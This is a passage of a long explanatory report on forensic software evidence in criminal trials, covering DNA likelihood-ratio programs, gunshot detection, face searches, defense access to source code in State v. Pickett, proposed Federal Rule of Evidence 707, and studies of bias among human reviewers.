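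The comparison with fingerprints answers the first of the three questions, because a method can be sound even if using it requires judgment. The second question is whether this operator's choices were sound, and the opinion contains little about that. It does not report how many contributors the operator entered or how many runs the company made. Its summary of Rule 702 lists the expert's qualifications, the reliability of the methodology and the relevance of the evidence, but does not separately list whether the expert applied the method reliably to the case.

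The best evidence on that question was a comparison that Cybergenetics ran itself. It analyzed the same data with programs from five other companies or groups, and each gave a ratio similar to TrueAllele's. A coding fault in TrueAllele alone is therefore unlikely to explain the result. The comparison protects less well against an analyst's bad choice, because all the programs started from the same laboratory data. If the operator also entered the same wrong number of contributors into each program, they could all agree on a misleading ratio.

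Anderson wanted the source code. The panel held that he did not need it to test the program, and it listed what his lawyers had received:

- the algorithm, meaning the mathematical procedure that the code carries out
- the use of a computer running TrueAllele
- the DNA profiles in the case, and about 27,000 others from a university laboratory
- records of the company's own testing
- a log of changes to the code, including bug fixes

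One of his experts had seen the code in an earlier case under a protective order but did not point to any flaw in it at the hearing. The expert cited an industry average of six errors per thousand lines of code, but the panel gave this little weight because nobody had connected the average to TrueAllele or to Anderson's ratio.

On this record the ruling is reasonable. A defense expert with a working copy of the program and a description of its method can run known samples through it and look for results that don't match. Such testing might well have exposed the missing loci in FST, whose users had no description of the function that removed them. The panel's reasoning is much less persuasive when the defendant receives only a final number. A New Jersey appeals court had ordered access to TrueAllele's code in *State v. Pickett* in 2021.

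Nobody claimed in *Anderson* that a person had changed TrueAllele's result after the program produced it, so the third question never arose. The decision strongly supports admitting a ratio that came straight from the program with its settings disclosed, but it would be poor support for admitting one run chosen from several or a gunshot location that an analyst had moved.

### Proposed Rule 707

Anderson got a two-day hearing because the government relied on an expert. A prosecutor may avoid such a hearing by having an officer read out the machine's conclusion, which a lay witness can do. Rule 902(13) offers another way by letting a qualified person certify in writing that an electronic system produces accurate results, so nobody has to come to court to authenticate the output.

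Both ways depend on the low standard for authentication, which applies even to Rule 901(b)(9)'s requirement that a process "produces an accurate result". The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules drafted Rule 707 to apply Rule 702's stricter standard when no expert testifies. The committee published the first version for comment in August 2025 and revised it in May 2026.

| | First version | Revised version |
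|---|---|---|
| Evidence covered | "Machine-generated" evidence that would need an expert if a person gave the same opinion | The same, but only for products of artificial intelligence |
| Standard | Rule 702's four conditions, by cross-reference | The same four conditions, written out |
| Expert needed to show reliability | Not specified | Ordinarily yes, with other proof allowed in exceptional circumstances |
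| Exemption | Simple scientific instruments | Facts a judge can accept without proof, such as distances from an online map |
| Advance notice to the other side | Not in the rule's text | Required |

According to a draft note to the revised version, evidence that meets the reliability standard automatically satisfies Rule 901(b)(9), the authentication rule, but authenticated evidence may still be inadmissible. In the committee's view, a certificate about the system would therefore not be enough.

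The note also suggests that judges examine whether developers trained the system on data representative of the people involved, whether anyone validated it in circumstances like those of the case, and whether independent evaluators have had access to it. Judges would also look at which records the system keeps and deletes, and whether somebody could reproduce or audit the output. For a gunshot report or a face search, the records would often reveal the most.

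Draft Rule 707 is unclear about whether it covers outputs that a person has changed. A prosecutor could argue that the rule doesn't cover the "gunshot" label in the Michael Williams case because a human reviewer, not artificial intelligence, reached that conclusion. The defense could then object that the label is hearsay, but *Weeden* shows that courts might not treat a reviewer's contribution as a separate human statement. A sentence in the note that treats the software and reviewer as one process would resolve the ambiguity.

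### The arguments over the rule

The committee received 59 written comments by its deadline. Three supported the first version as written, 27 supported it with changes, and 27 opposed it.

The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed the rule because AI output often serves the same purpose as expert testimony and should meet the same standard. The ACLU and the New York City Bar Association argued that people were already presenting such output without experts, especially in criminal cases. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender in Idaho, told the committee that a plain software copy of a phone's data may not need an expert. But if an AI tool then infers from the copy which contacts matter, she said, the result is an opinion and needs one.

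The Department of Justice opposed any version of the rule. Its representative, Elizabeth Shapiro, said the problem had not yet appeared in court and that judges could already demand an expert when they needed one. She also worried that the rule would cover familiar technologies that combine AI with older software. In a statement in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Hearing* (2026), a witness likewise called it improbable that anyone would offer such technical evidence without an expert.

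State courts have already seen something very close to it. In *Weeden*, a detective presented the ShotSpotter summary without any company witness, and *Thornton* also involved a lay witness. The department may be right about federal trials, but many states copy the federal rules, so state cases are relevant too.

Another objection came from the Washington Legal Foundation, which shared the rule's aim of keeping out unreliable evidence. In *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026), it argued that the text would probably encourage such evidence instead. The worry is that a rule describing how to admit AI output without an expert can look like permission to do so. Andrea Roth, who had advised the committee, answered that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

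Roth is right about the existing law, but critics had reason to fear how lawyers would use the first version. The committee's staff prepared three alternatives. One would always require an expert to establish reliability, and the strictest would also require an expert at trial whom the defense could cross-examine. Members preferred the middle option in the table, which normally requires an expert but could occasionally accept strong validation studies instead. That exception should rarely apply to the three tools here, since a validation study can't explain an analyst's choices in a particular case.

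### Back for further study

The committee decided on May 7, 2026, that the changes were large enough to require a second round of public comment, but it did not ask for one because it wanted technical experts and trial lawyers to examine the draft first. It reported this in June to the Standing Committee, which oversees the federal rules committees. In September, the Standing Committee (2026) listed Rule 707 only as still under consideration.

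The advisory committee met in Boston on October 15 and opened with a panel on *deepfakes*, realistic fabrications made with AI. Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, reports that a policy lawyer at OpenAI told the members she did not expect a scientific method for detecting AI images to emerge. A product manager at Meta told them that people can't distinguish the newest synthetic media from authentic material. The panel was relevant to a companion proposal, Rule 901(c), under which a party who produced real evidence that an item was an AI fabrication would force the other side to prove that the item was more likely than not authentic. That proposal too was still a working draft that the committee had not approved.

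The proposal on fabrication would do little about most of the changes in this field, because a wrong label on a genuine recording or photograph is not a fabrication. Rule 707 is the draft that addresses whether the machine's conclusion is sound, but by the autumn it looked less likely to be adopted. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules project. Bellin's abstract, which Solum posted on the day of the Boston meeting, already treats the federal proposal as a casualty of public comment and adds that the states have not agreed on a solution either.

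Even if the rule were revived quickly, it would take years to affect a trial. In May, the committee's chair, Judge Jesse Furman, said that a rule published in the summer of 2026 could not take effect before December 2028. Publication in 2027 would move the earliest date to the end of 2029. The Standing Committee next meets on January 5, 2027, according to PolicyRisk's *Judicial Committee Schedules Another Meeting on Evidence Rules*. Until a rule passes, a defendant facing machine output offered without an expert has to persuade the judge to apply Rule 702 anyway.

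### England's presumption

Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. The party relying on the computer has to show that it was reliable only if the other side produces such evidence.

Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors to show that a computer had been operating properly before they could use its records. In the 1990s the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended repeal. It thought that most computer errors were either immediately obvious or caused by data entry mistakes, and that the requirement had become a burden with little benefit. Parliament repealed the section in 1999, and the ordinary presumption that machines were working properly took its place.

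The Post Office prosecuted its branch managers, known as *subpostmasters*, over money it claimed was missing from their branches. It based these claims on Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu. More than 900 people were convicted in cases that used Horizon data. In December 2019, after a civil trial, a High Court judge found that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls. He also found that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office had denied for years. Parliament overturned most of the remaining convictions by statute in 2024.

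The remote changes defeated both halves of the Law Commission's reasoning. A subpostmaster could not see that someone at Fujitsu had inserted a transaction, and the resulting figure looked like every other entry. People also stretch the presumption too far when they treat it as a guarantee of the final record, because a computer can work properly while displaying a number that somebody has changed.

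The Ministry of Justice consulted on reform from January to April 2025, and the presumption was still in force when the consultation closed. The ministry was considering stricter treatment for evidence generated by software, but not for everyday digital material such as text messages, photographs and breath-test readings. This distinction makes sense as a way to avoid returning to section 69, under which trivial records could cause long disputes. It would be hard to apply to a face search, which starts with an ordinary photograph and ends with a software-generated ranking of strangers.

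Moving the burden would help defendants only if they could also see the records. The subpostmasters could not easily produce evidence of faults because the Post Office and Fujitsu held the error logs, and the Post Office resisted handing them over.

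## What the defense may examine

The subpostmasters needed Fujitsu's error logs, but a defendant facing a gunshot report, a face search or a DNA ratio may need something else. Lawyers and judges who argue about "access" to a tool may mean the file on the case, a chance to run the tool again, the records of how well it works, or the source code. Each can expose errors that the other three leave hidden, so granting one does not settle whether the defense should get the others.

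### Four kinds of access

The *case file* holds the raw data, the notes, the messages exchanged with police and every version of the output. Suppose a gunshot analyst computes a location from seven sensors, hears from a detective where the body was found, and recomputes with the five sensors that put the shot there. A defense expert who repeats the five-sensor calculation gets the same address. The code has no fault and the company's test results are good, so the expert can find the problem only from the seven-sensor version and the detective's message. But the file is little help if the software is wrong, because every version may contain the same error.

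A *rerun* means using the tool on the case data with different settings. Suppose an analyst assumes that three people contributed to a DNA mixture and gets a likelihood ratio of two million. The file records that assumption, but assuming four contributors would be equally reasonable and would give a ratio of 900. Someone has to run the second calculation to find out how much the result depends on that choice. A rerun needs the same version of the program and reproduces any fault in it. Face searches are the hardest to repeat, because police keep adding photographs to the database. Gunshot locations are the easiest, since an expert with the arrival times and the sensors' relative positions can calculate them without the company's software.

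*Test records and error reports* show how the tool performed on samples with known answers and which faults its users have reported. Suppose a laboratory adopts a new chemical kit that produces taller stutter peaks than the program allows for, so the program counts some of them as another person's DNA. The file would look normal, a rerun would give the same ratio, and the code would follow its method exactly, but the laboratory's tests on known mixtures made with the new kit would reveal the error. Good test results prove little about a case whose sample is unlike any in the tests.

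Reading source code can uncover undocumented behavior. Suppose a program sometimes fails to estimate a value at one locus and substitutes a fixed guess without reporting it, which raises a ratio from five million to fifty million. Testing could miss this error because either figure would count as a correct inclusion. FST had a real fault of this type, since it dropped loci. Reading the code can't show whether an analyst chose sensible settings and, as Michael King argued in *Miles*, it reveals little about current face-matching systems.

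### The request in *State v. Pickett*

On the night of April 16, 2017, two officers in an unmarked car in Jersey City saw two men raise handguns and fire into a group of people. One person died, and a bullet wounded a ten-year-old girl in a car. Police arrested Corey Pickett and Jonathan Ferrara within a few blocks and found a revolver and a ski mask along Pickett's route. *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, 2021) gives the fullest account of the dispute that followed.

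The state laboratory linked Pickett to the mask by ordinary DNA methods, but the swabs from the guns were too poor for those methods. Prosecutors sent the data to Cybergenetics, whose TrueAllele program linked Pickett to the revolver. New Jersey's criminal courts used the *Frye* test at the time, and no judge there had ruled on TrueAllele. Mark Perlin, the company's co-founder, testified for two days in April 2019. Pickett's new lawyers, from the public defender's office, made a long request that involved all four kinds of access before they cross-examined Perlin.

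| Access | What the defense wanted | What it had or could get |
|---|---|---|
| Case file | The laboratory's notes, raw data and controls, and messages and crash reports from the TrueAllele work | Material on the analysis in his case |
| Rerun | Code that its expert could compile and run | Use of the finished program online |
| Test records | Inputs, settings, false matches and crashes from the validation studies | More than thirty studies and papers |
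| Source code | The version used in the case, with outside components and design documents | Supervised viewing |

Cybergenetics first offered to let an expert view the code at a time and place the company chose, on an isolated computer, with a company representative present and a video camera running. The expert could not bring a phone, could take notes only by hand, and had to hand them over afterward. Any breach would carry an automatic $1,000,000 penalty. The agreement also excluded anyone with a "commercial, research or employment interest" in competing products. The word "research" could have ruled out many of the academics best able to understand the program.

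Negotiations softened some of these terms. The expert could work at the prosecutor's office, pay no inspection fee and keep the notes. The rule on handwriting and the automatic penalty stayed, and the penalty would apply even to careless handling. The defense would also have to carry $3 million in liability insurance and accept the jurisdiction of Pennsylvania's courts.

Pickett's expert was Nathaniel Adams, a systems engineer who had reviewed the code of FST and STRmix. He objected that he could not run the code, document what he found or consult a biologist or statistician by email. Perlin estimated that reading all 170,000 lines at ten lines an hour would take about eight and a half years. He offered this as an argument against reviewing the code, but the appeals court cited it against the state, reasoning that an expert limited to reading could never finish.

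The trial judge, Patrick Arre, refused the request in June 2020. In the Superior Court of New Jersey's *Motion to Compel Opinion and Order* (2020), he found that testing had shown TrueAllele to be reliable. He noted that crime laboratories using such software don't get the code either, and that the state was willing to let the expert view it and take notes. The state's offer is hard to reconcile with his other reasons, because it had value only if the code was relevant, and in that case he needed to decide whether the terms were fair.

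### The two-step test

The appeals court reversed him on February 3, 2021. In the first step of its test, whoever wants to keep material secret must show that it is a trade secret or otherwise confidential. Cybergenetics had guarded its code closely and met that requirement. The burden then shifts to the defendant to show a "particularized need", and the judge considers four factors:

1. whether there is a rational basis for ordering disclosure, including support from expert testimony
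2. how specific the request is
3. how a court can protect the company's property
4. anything else particular to the case

Adams's 24-page declaration was the main support for the first factor. In 2020, in *State v. Ghigliotty*, the same court had thrown out an order to disclose the algorithms of a ballistics-imaging system because no expert had explained why the defense needed them. The itemized request satisfied the second factor. On the third, the judges compared the company's terms with a model order for patent cases in the federal court for Northern California. That order governs disputes between direct competitors, yet it includes no financial penalty and lets experts print portions of the code.

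On the fourth factor, the judges reasoned that a technician can check a breath tester against a blood sample, but nobody can look up the true likelihood ratio of a mixture, so reading the code is the closest substitute. Their reasoning overstates the difficulty of checking accuracy, since tests on non-contributors can reveal inflated ratios, except among the largest ratios.

The panel acknowledged that eighteen courts had refused requests for TrueAllele's code. It called these rulings a "house of cards" because many of them relied on *Commonwealth v. Foley*, a 2012 Pennsylvania decision that had relied on two studies Perlin had helped write.

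The panel itself wrongly stated that analysts discovered errors in STRmix after the company had to reveal its code, though later in the same opinion it accepted that testing had found them first. STRmix (2021) published a correction within two weeks. The mistake weakens the opinion, but FST still supported the panel's central point.

### What came of the order

The Superior Court of New Jersey, the trial court in a murder case, issued its *Protective Order for Litigation Involving Trade Secrets* on March 1, 2021. The order clearly originated in civil litigation, since it cites a federal civil rule and still contains a template's drafting notes. It gives source code the highest level of protection. Lawyers, their experts and a few others may see the code if they sign an undertaking, but current and former employees of competitors may not serve as experts.

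Three days later the state supreme court put the appeals court's ruling on hold and invited briefs. In the *Brief and Appendix on Behalf of the Attorney General Amicus Curiae*, the Attorney General of New Jersey complained that defense lawyers had already cited *Pickett* twice to demand code for unrelated software in a child pornography case. On March 22, prosecutors asked for permission to appeal. That motion is the last entry for the case in Cybergenetics' *TrueAllele Source Code*, a list of rulings that runs to February 2026.

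*Pickett* still has some influence in New Jersey. Its author, Judge Douglas Fasciale, later joined the state supreme court and wrote the *Miles* opinion, which also requires a showing of particular need before source code is disclosed. The state's criminal courts have since replaced *Frye* with a test modeled on *Daubert*, so a judge applying *Pickett* today has to adapt it.

Most other courts have not given the defense access to the code. Cybergenetics lists 24 cases in which the code was an issue, and judges ordered production in three, including *Pickett*. In the second, a California prosecution of Martell Chubbs for a 1977 murder, an appeals court reversed the order. In the third, the Virginia case *Commonwealth v. Watson*, nobody filed a motion to block the request. A Georgia judge refused access as recently as February 2026.

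### The trade-secret argument

The case for secrecy rests on three premises, the first being that companies will not invest in forensic software unless they can keep rivals from copying it. Perlin has testified that Cybergenetics spent millions on TrueAllele, and he counted at least ten groups with similar products. The judges in *Foley* reasoned that nobody could market TrueAllele "if it were available for free".

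*Trade Secrecy and Innovation in Forensic Technology* (Siems, Strandburg and Vincent, 2022) examines whether the aims of trade secret law justify withholding forensic software code from the defense. The law punishes theft but lets competitors work out the same information independently or by taking a product apart, and disclosure under a court order is not theft. Laboratories also choose software largely by whether judges will admit its results, and each favorable ruling makes the next one easier to get. A rival that copied the code would still need its own series of favorable rulings.

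That is a good reply where the rival is a newcomer, but a weaker one where the rival is STRmix, which already has the rulings and could quickly adopt a good idea. Even so, the judges in *Foley* confused showing the code to one expert, who can't use it for anything else, with making the software free.

The second premise is that secrets leak. In *Corey Pickett Case Puts New Jersey Courts and TrueAllele Head-to-Head*, Perlin told Forensic Magazine that software pirates can easily copy text files. A protective order can't retrieve a leaked file, and a company may struggle to prove who leaked it. But courts accept that risk in civil suits, where the opposing party is often a competitor. STRmix lets defense experts examine its code under a non-disclosure agreement and remains the leading program of its kind in the United States, with 89 laboratory systems using it by November 2024. This suggests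 that controlled inspection need not ruin a company.

In *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets*, a 2018 article in the Stanford Law Review, law professor Rebecca Wexler argued that courts should recognize no trade-secret privilege in criminal cases because protective orders are enough to safeguard the owner's interests. Under her proposal, defendants would still have to show that the material was relevant. The court in *Pickett* instead kept the privilege and made the defendant overcome it, which favors defendants who can afford to hire an expert like Adams before seeing any of the material.

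The third premise is that outside testing is enough. Perlin said, "Lawyers read, scientists test," and compared source code to a car's blueprints and testing to driving the car. This premise is the strongest of the three because it would hold even if secrecy had no commercial value.

### Can testing replace code review?

STRmix provides the best evidence for Perlin's view. According to the Attorney General of New Jersey, outsiders inspected its code three times and found no fault that affected its performance, although some faults were present at the time. Odd results during use revealed three of the fourteen faults known by then, and separate calculations of the program's intermediate results revealed the other eleven.

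The amount of testing is also impressive. *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro* (2025), the Monmouth County Prosecutor's brief defending STRmix, cites John Buckleton's testimony that the software's developers have run over nine billion comparisons with people who did not contribute to a mixture. A study of 31 laboratories published 28 million of these comparisons.

Such comparisons are good at catching false matches, which jurors most need to know about, but poor at catching ratios that are merely the wrong size. If a fault made every ratio ten times too large, a non-contributor whose ratio should be one in a billion would get one in 100 million, and a contributor whose ratio should be five million would get fifty million. The first would still be correctly excluded and the second correctly included. Someone could detect the fault by averaging the non-contributors' ratios, which should come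 to about 1, but only if there were enough comparisons and the fault occurred often.

Checking the size of the ratio directly requires calculating it another way. An American standard for validating such programs, quoted by the Monmouth County Prosecutor, gives single-person samples and simple two-person mixtures as examples of where this is possible. Ratios for the complex mixtures that laboratories buy the software to analyze are much harder to check.

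A small change in input can also make software fail. If a bridge holds ten tons and twenty tons, it is fairly sure to hold fifteen. But a program may run different code for a sample with one extra peak, so correct results on a simpler sample and a more complex one give less assurance about a sample in between. Mats Heimdahl and Jeanna Matthews, computer scientists who filed a brief for Pickett's side, made this point about TrueAllele.

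Test results also apply only to the version tested. According to Upturn, a nonprofit that supported Pickett, the version used in his case was newer than every validation study the state had cited. A test of an old version can't catch an error introduced in a new one unless someone repeats the test on the new version.

Testing a program and reading its code partly overlap. The separate calculations that exposed eleven of STRmix's faults required a view of the program's intermediate results, which someone who types in a sample and receives only a final number does not have. Adams wanted to compile and run TrueAllele with the code in front of him, which would have combined the two methods. Where that is impossible, a working copy with the full algorithm and a log of changes, which the defendant in *Anderson* received, is a reasonable second best, but a working copy alone is not.

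### What reviews have cost and found

Code reviews have a mixed record. The review of FST exposed the missing loci. The three inspections of STRmix missed faults, although Adams testified that he had learned important things about how it worked. In *State v. Chun* (2008), New Jersey's highest court ordered the maker of the Alcotest, a breath tester, to disclose its code. Reviewers found errors, two of which affected how prosecutors had used the device's results, but the court still accepted the device with conditions. The defense expert in *Anderson* who had seen TrueAllele's code identified no flaw in it.

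The biggest problem in *Pickett* was delay. The trial judge postponed argument at least seven times while the sides tried to agree on terms, and about a year and a half passed between the request and the appeals court's ruling. In *Watson*, sixteen months passed between the order to produce the code and the protective order.

Reviewing test records instead can take months. Keith Inman, a defense expert in the Caneiro case, could not finish assessing the data behind the New Jersey State Police laboratory's validation of STRmix. He estimated that data from a second laboratory would take him another six to eight months. Prosecutors treated the amount of data as proof of thorough testing, and they may be right, but a defendant awaiting trial can't check it in time. The judge denied Caneiro's motion in an order of roughly 200 pages, posted by New Jersey Courts.

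Secrecy terms also limit what reviewers can do with what they find. Under the *Pickett* protective order, people may use the code, and anything they extract from it, only for that case, and the duty of confidentiality continues after the case ends. An expert who found a serious error might therefore be unable to warn defendants in other cases. The order exempts information that becomes public at trial, but Pickett's lawyers wanted the code for a pretrial hearing, and most criminal cases end in a plea. Other defendants learned the details of FST's fault because a federal judge later unsealed the code.

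Gunshot-detection companies have refused disclosure at an earlier stage. In *Rios*, SoundThinking withheld the calculations behind a revised location. These calculations are closer to a case file than to a program's design, and competitors would gain little from learning which echoes an analyst removed on one night in Springfield. A judge could reasonably order the company to disclose such records without deciding the trade-secret question.

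### Statutes and bills

Judges in many states already have some power to reject a claim of secrecy. New Jersey's statute recognizes a trade-secret privilege only if it will not "conceal fraud or otherwise work injustice", and Upturn relied on that wording in *Pickett*. But a defendant often can't show injustice without first seeing the secret.

Mark Takano, a Democratic congressman from California, proposed a firmer rule in the Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act. Siems and colleagues compare its first two versions.

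| Measure | Effect on secrecy claims | Status |
|---|---|---|
| H.R. 4368 (2019) | Would have ended trade-secret protection for evidence a criminal defendant was otherwise entitled to obtain | Did not pass |
| H.R. 2438 (2021) | Would have ended the privilege for relevant evidence in federal criminal proceedings and given defendants the source code | Did not pass |
| Idaho H.B. 118 (2019) | Bars trade-secret claims against requests by parties to a criminal case, but only for algorithms that assess risk before trial | Enacted |

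The change between the two federal versions matters because states bring most criminal prosecutions. The narrower 2021 text would not have applied to *Pickett*, *Wakefield* or *Rios*. Idaho's law covers software that helps judges decide whom to release before trial, not gunshot detectors, face searches or DNA programs.

A broad ban would remove a company's reason for refusing to hand over an earlier location or the settings of a discarded run, but the defense still could not get them if the company had overwritten them.

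## Who may change an output

Six groups can alter an output or what it appears to mean: the gunshot-detection company's live reviewers, its forensic analysts, police and dispatchers, laboratory analysts, prosecutors, and software developers. Accredited laboratories amend their reports under a published standard, while the gunshot-detection company's staff work mostly under the company's own policies, which it can change.

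### The gunshot company's staff

A live reviewer can overrule the software. According to SoundThinking's *ShotSpotter Privacy Protections Overview* (2026), the reviewer hears only the suspected gunfire and one second of sound before and after it. That limit protects conversations near the sensors, but the reviewer may not hear earlier bangs that would point to fireworks.

The best protection against reviewer bias is to have the reviewer check an alert before police receive it. In the Michael Williams case, the reviewer replaced the firecracker label before police received the alert, according to IPVM's *Shotspotter vs Vice On Altering Evidence Allegations*, so the change could not have been made to help a detective who had a suspect in mind.

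Forensic analysts lack that protection, because their work usually begins with a request from investigators. In the Simmons prosecution, Paul Greene testified that the company had dropped the "helicopter" label because the Rochester police told it to. Burke and colleagues reported that he said such changes happen "all the time" and that the company trusts its police customers to be honest. At a San Francisco murder trial in 2017, he testified that an analyst had moved an alert by a block, which put it at the crime scene.

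A Chicago case shows why police make these requests. Someone shot a federal agent in 2018, and the system recorded only two shots, both fired by law enforcement. Police asked the company to look again, and an analyst found five more, according to *Shots in the Dark*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The first count was almost certainly too low, since somebody else must have fired at the agent. The later count helped prosecutors convict Ernesto Godinez, whom no camera had recorded firing a gun. A federal appeals court ruled in 2021 that the trial judge should have examined the data's reliability before jurors heard it, but upheld the conviction because of the other evidence.

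Techdirt's *Investigation Of ShotSpotter's Practices Is Raising Questions* quotes the company's 2021 claims that it had never altered a court-admissible forensic report to fit a police narrative and that these reports are "100% exact" on the number, timing and location of shots. The denial does not cover a change that police suggested and an analyst honestly believed was correct. The claim of exactness is hard to accept because two analysts in the California case placed the same event 43 meters apart.

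Few outside rules limit what these analysts do. SoundThinking told Williams's lawyer in court filings that it had no formal training materials for its forensic experts, who learn on the job. The company says police and prosecutors can no longer get extended audio for court cases, like the clip the Rochester police received. A defense expert could use such a clip too, but if the company's analysts can still listen to longer recordings, the policy makes them the only people who can check for a missed shot or an echo.

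### Police and dispatchers

Police and dispatchers judged the sounds until 2011. Burke and colleagues found that they could once also make some of the changes to location or shot count that company employees make now. In a case from before 2011, the person who confirmed a gunshot may therefore have worked for the department that made the arrest.

Current rules vary by city. The San Francisco Department of Emergency Management's *Gunshot Detection Hardware and Services* allows dispatchers to receive an alert and create a call for officers to respond, and prohibits every other use. The policy binds the department's staff and contractors, so it does not stop a detective from calling the company.

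Police have more direct control over face searches. The same officer may choose the probe image, edit it, pick a candidate and write the report. Teddy Roque seems to have handled most of these steps in the Miles investigation. If Osorio's complaint is accurate, a policy that a match is only a lead may not restrain such an officer.

### Laboratories, prosecutors and developers

A DNA analyst has wide discretion before writing a report and much less afterward. ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, requires a laboratory that changes an issued report to identify the change and, where appropriate, give the reason. If the laboratory replaces the whole report, the new one must have its own identifier and refer to the one it replaces. A similar rule would have required Ronald Cayabyab's report in *Rios* to refer to the earlier location, and probably to the echoes he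 removed, which it never mentioned.

The amendment rule leaves a large gap because it applies only after the laboratory has issued a report. It does not cover an analyst who runs a mixture four times and reports the fourth result. Professional guidelines cover more of the analysis, but laboratories can treat them as advice. The 2010 guidelines of the Scientific Working Group on DNA Analysis Methods called for a statistic with every relevant inclusion of a suspect. Dror and Hampikian (2011), in *Subjectivity and bias in forensic DNA mixture interpretation*, noted that the guidelines were not binding and that accreditation did not depend on following them.

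Prosecutors rarely change the data, but they can commission another analysis and choose which result to present to the jury, as they tried to do in the Hillary case. The *Brady* duty may require them to disclose an inconclusive first analysis, but it doesn't stop them from asking for a second one.

A developer's software update can affect every later case. The FBI's quality standards require DNA laboratories to evaluate modified software and document which tests they will run. But the evaluation still depends largely on the laboratory's judgment of how serious the change is, and that judgment can be poor. New York's laboratory, for example, decided that dropping loci had not affected FST's method.

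The gunshot company asks its police customers to report shell casings, bullet holes and witness accounts, which it calls "ground truth", and uses them to help train its classifier. Clare Garvie, the Georgetown researcher, told the AP she was "aghast", because incomplete police observations could contaminate the model. That risk is real, but the company needs physical evidence because it is among the few outside checks on a label. The company would do the most damage if it treated an alert with no casings as a false alarm, or one with no complaint as a confirmed shot.

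### What case facts do to DNA and fingerprint examiners

The study usually cited on bias in DNA analysis re-examined evidence from a gang rape case in Georgia. One attacker had accused other men in exchange for a lighter sentence, and state law required corroboration before prosecutors could use his testimony. The analysts on the case concluded that they could not exclude one of the accused men as a contributor to a DNA mixture. Dror and Hampikian gave the same data to 17 analysts at an accredited government laboratory without telling them about the accusation. Twelve excluded the man, four called the data inconclusive, and one agreed with the original analysts.

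The experiment is better evidence of disagreement among analysts than of bias. All 17 analysts worked under the same guidelines but reached three different conclusions. The experiment had no comparison group that knew about the plea deal, however, so the original analysts may have differed for another reason, such as their laboratory's rules. The researchers acknowledged that real casework makes it hard to draw firm conclusions.

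An earlier fingerprint experiment came closer to isolating the effect of case facts because it compared examiners with themselves. The examiners changed 17 percent of their past judgments after researchers led them to believe that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) describes that result and adds that such facts have the most influence when the evidence is ambiguous, and evidence that needs reworking usually is.

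### What reviewers of face searches miss

Face reviewers make many errors even when they know nothing about a case. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) showed people lists of eight faces that software had picked from more than a million Australian passport photographs. Half of the lists included an older photograph of the right person. Participants had 18 seconds to choose a face or say that the person was absent.

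| Group | Number of people | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained volunteers | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport officers who routinely check such lists | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

Answering "absent" every time would have scored 50 percent, slightly better than the passport officers, but would never have found anyone. The officers' years on the job made no difference. The specialists missed the right face as often as everyone else but chose a wrong one less often, and choosing a wrong face can get an innocent person arrested. With only seven specialists, the size of their advantage is uncertain.

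Stewart and Kukucka tested how case information affects reviewers. They showed 149 online volunteers a picture of a criminal suspect and three faces that a search had supposedly returned, all of presumably innocent people. In one task, the researchers randomly described one man as having committed similar crimes, another as having been in prison at the time, and the third as a military veteran. Among participants who picked someone, 51.2 percent chose the man with the similar crimes, when about 33 percent would have done so if the descriptions had no effect. In the other task, the researchers randomly gave the faces confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. Participants rated the face with the highest score as most similar to the suspect but did not pick it more often.

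Only 21 of the experiment's 149 participants passed the attention check as the researchers had planned it. The first task also used only Black faces and the second only White ones, so the experiment can't show that a criminal history matters more than a score. Still, it suggests that police should not show a reviewer the face and the criminal record together, which some systems allow.

A computer's decision can also change a reviewer's answer. *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020) found that an earlier decision influenced 376 volunteers to the same degree whether they thought it came from a person or a computer. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025), 129 people judged whether two photographs showed the same person, then saw a simulated system's answer and could change their own.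 Their accuracy rose from 65.3 to 78.9 percent, but the system alone was right 92.3 percent of the time. The system was wrong in 774 trials, and in 138 of those people changed a correct answer to match it.

Making the software stricter also makes the reviewer's job harder. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, showed 801 untrained volunteers high-quality photographs of pairs of strangers whom commercial software had wrongly matched. Volunteers accepted under 10 percent of the wrong matches that passed only a loose threshold, but over 20 percent of those that passed a strict one, because only very close look-alikes get that far. The strict threshold is still safer overall because it lets through roughly one-hundredth as many false matches, which far outweighs the doubling of human error. But police can't assume that a reviewer will catch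 the errors that remain, especially on blurred images.

### Judging the data first

Under *sequential unmasking*, an analyst interprets the evidence and records the result before seeing information that could suggest an answer. *Sequential Unmasking* (Krane, Ford and colleagues, 2008) proposed it for DNA. Krane, a biologist at Wright State University, later summarized it as the "controversial idea" that analysts should reach and record conclusions about evidence samples before looking at reference samples.

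Suppose a DNA mixture has a faint peak at allele 21. The analyst decides whether the peak is real DNA or noise, estimates the number of contributors, and records both judgments before seeing the suspect's profile. If the suspect has a 21, the analyst can't change the peak from noise to real without leaving a record of the change. A 2015 version of the procedure, *linear sequential unmasking*, extends it to other kinds of forensic comparison. Examiners may revise their first analysis after seeing the reference material, but only if they document the revision.

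In a *blind review*, a second qualified person repeats the work without knowing the first analyst's answer, to keep that answer from influencing the result. If the second person only reads and signs the first person's report, the signature is weak evidence that an independent analyst would have agreed.

Stewart and Kukucka suggest ways to apply both ideas to face searches. The system could hide scores and personal histories, shuffle the candidates, and reveal the hidden information only after the reviewer has recorded a choice. An agency could also add faces of people who could not have committed the crime, such as someone who had already died. Because picking one of these faces is a known error, the agency could measure an error rate that it can't get from ordinary casework.

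### The case for telling the analyst

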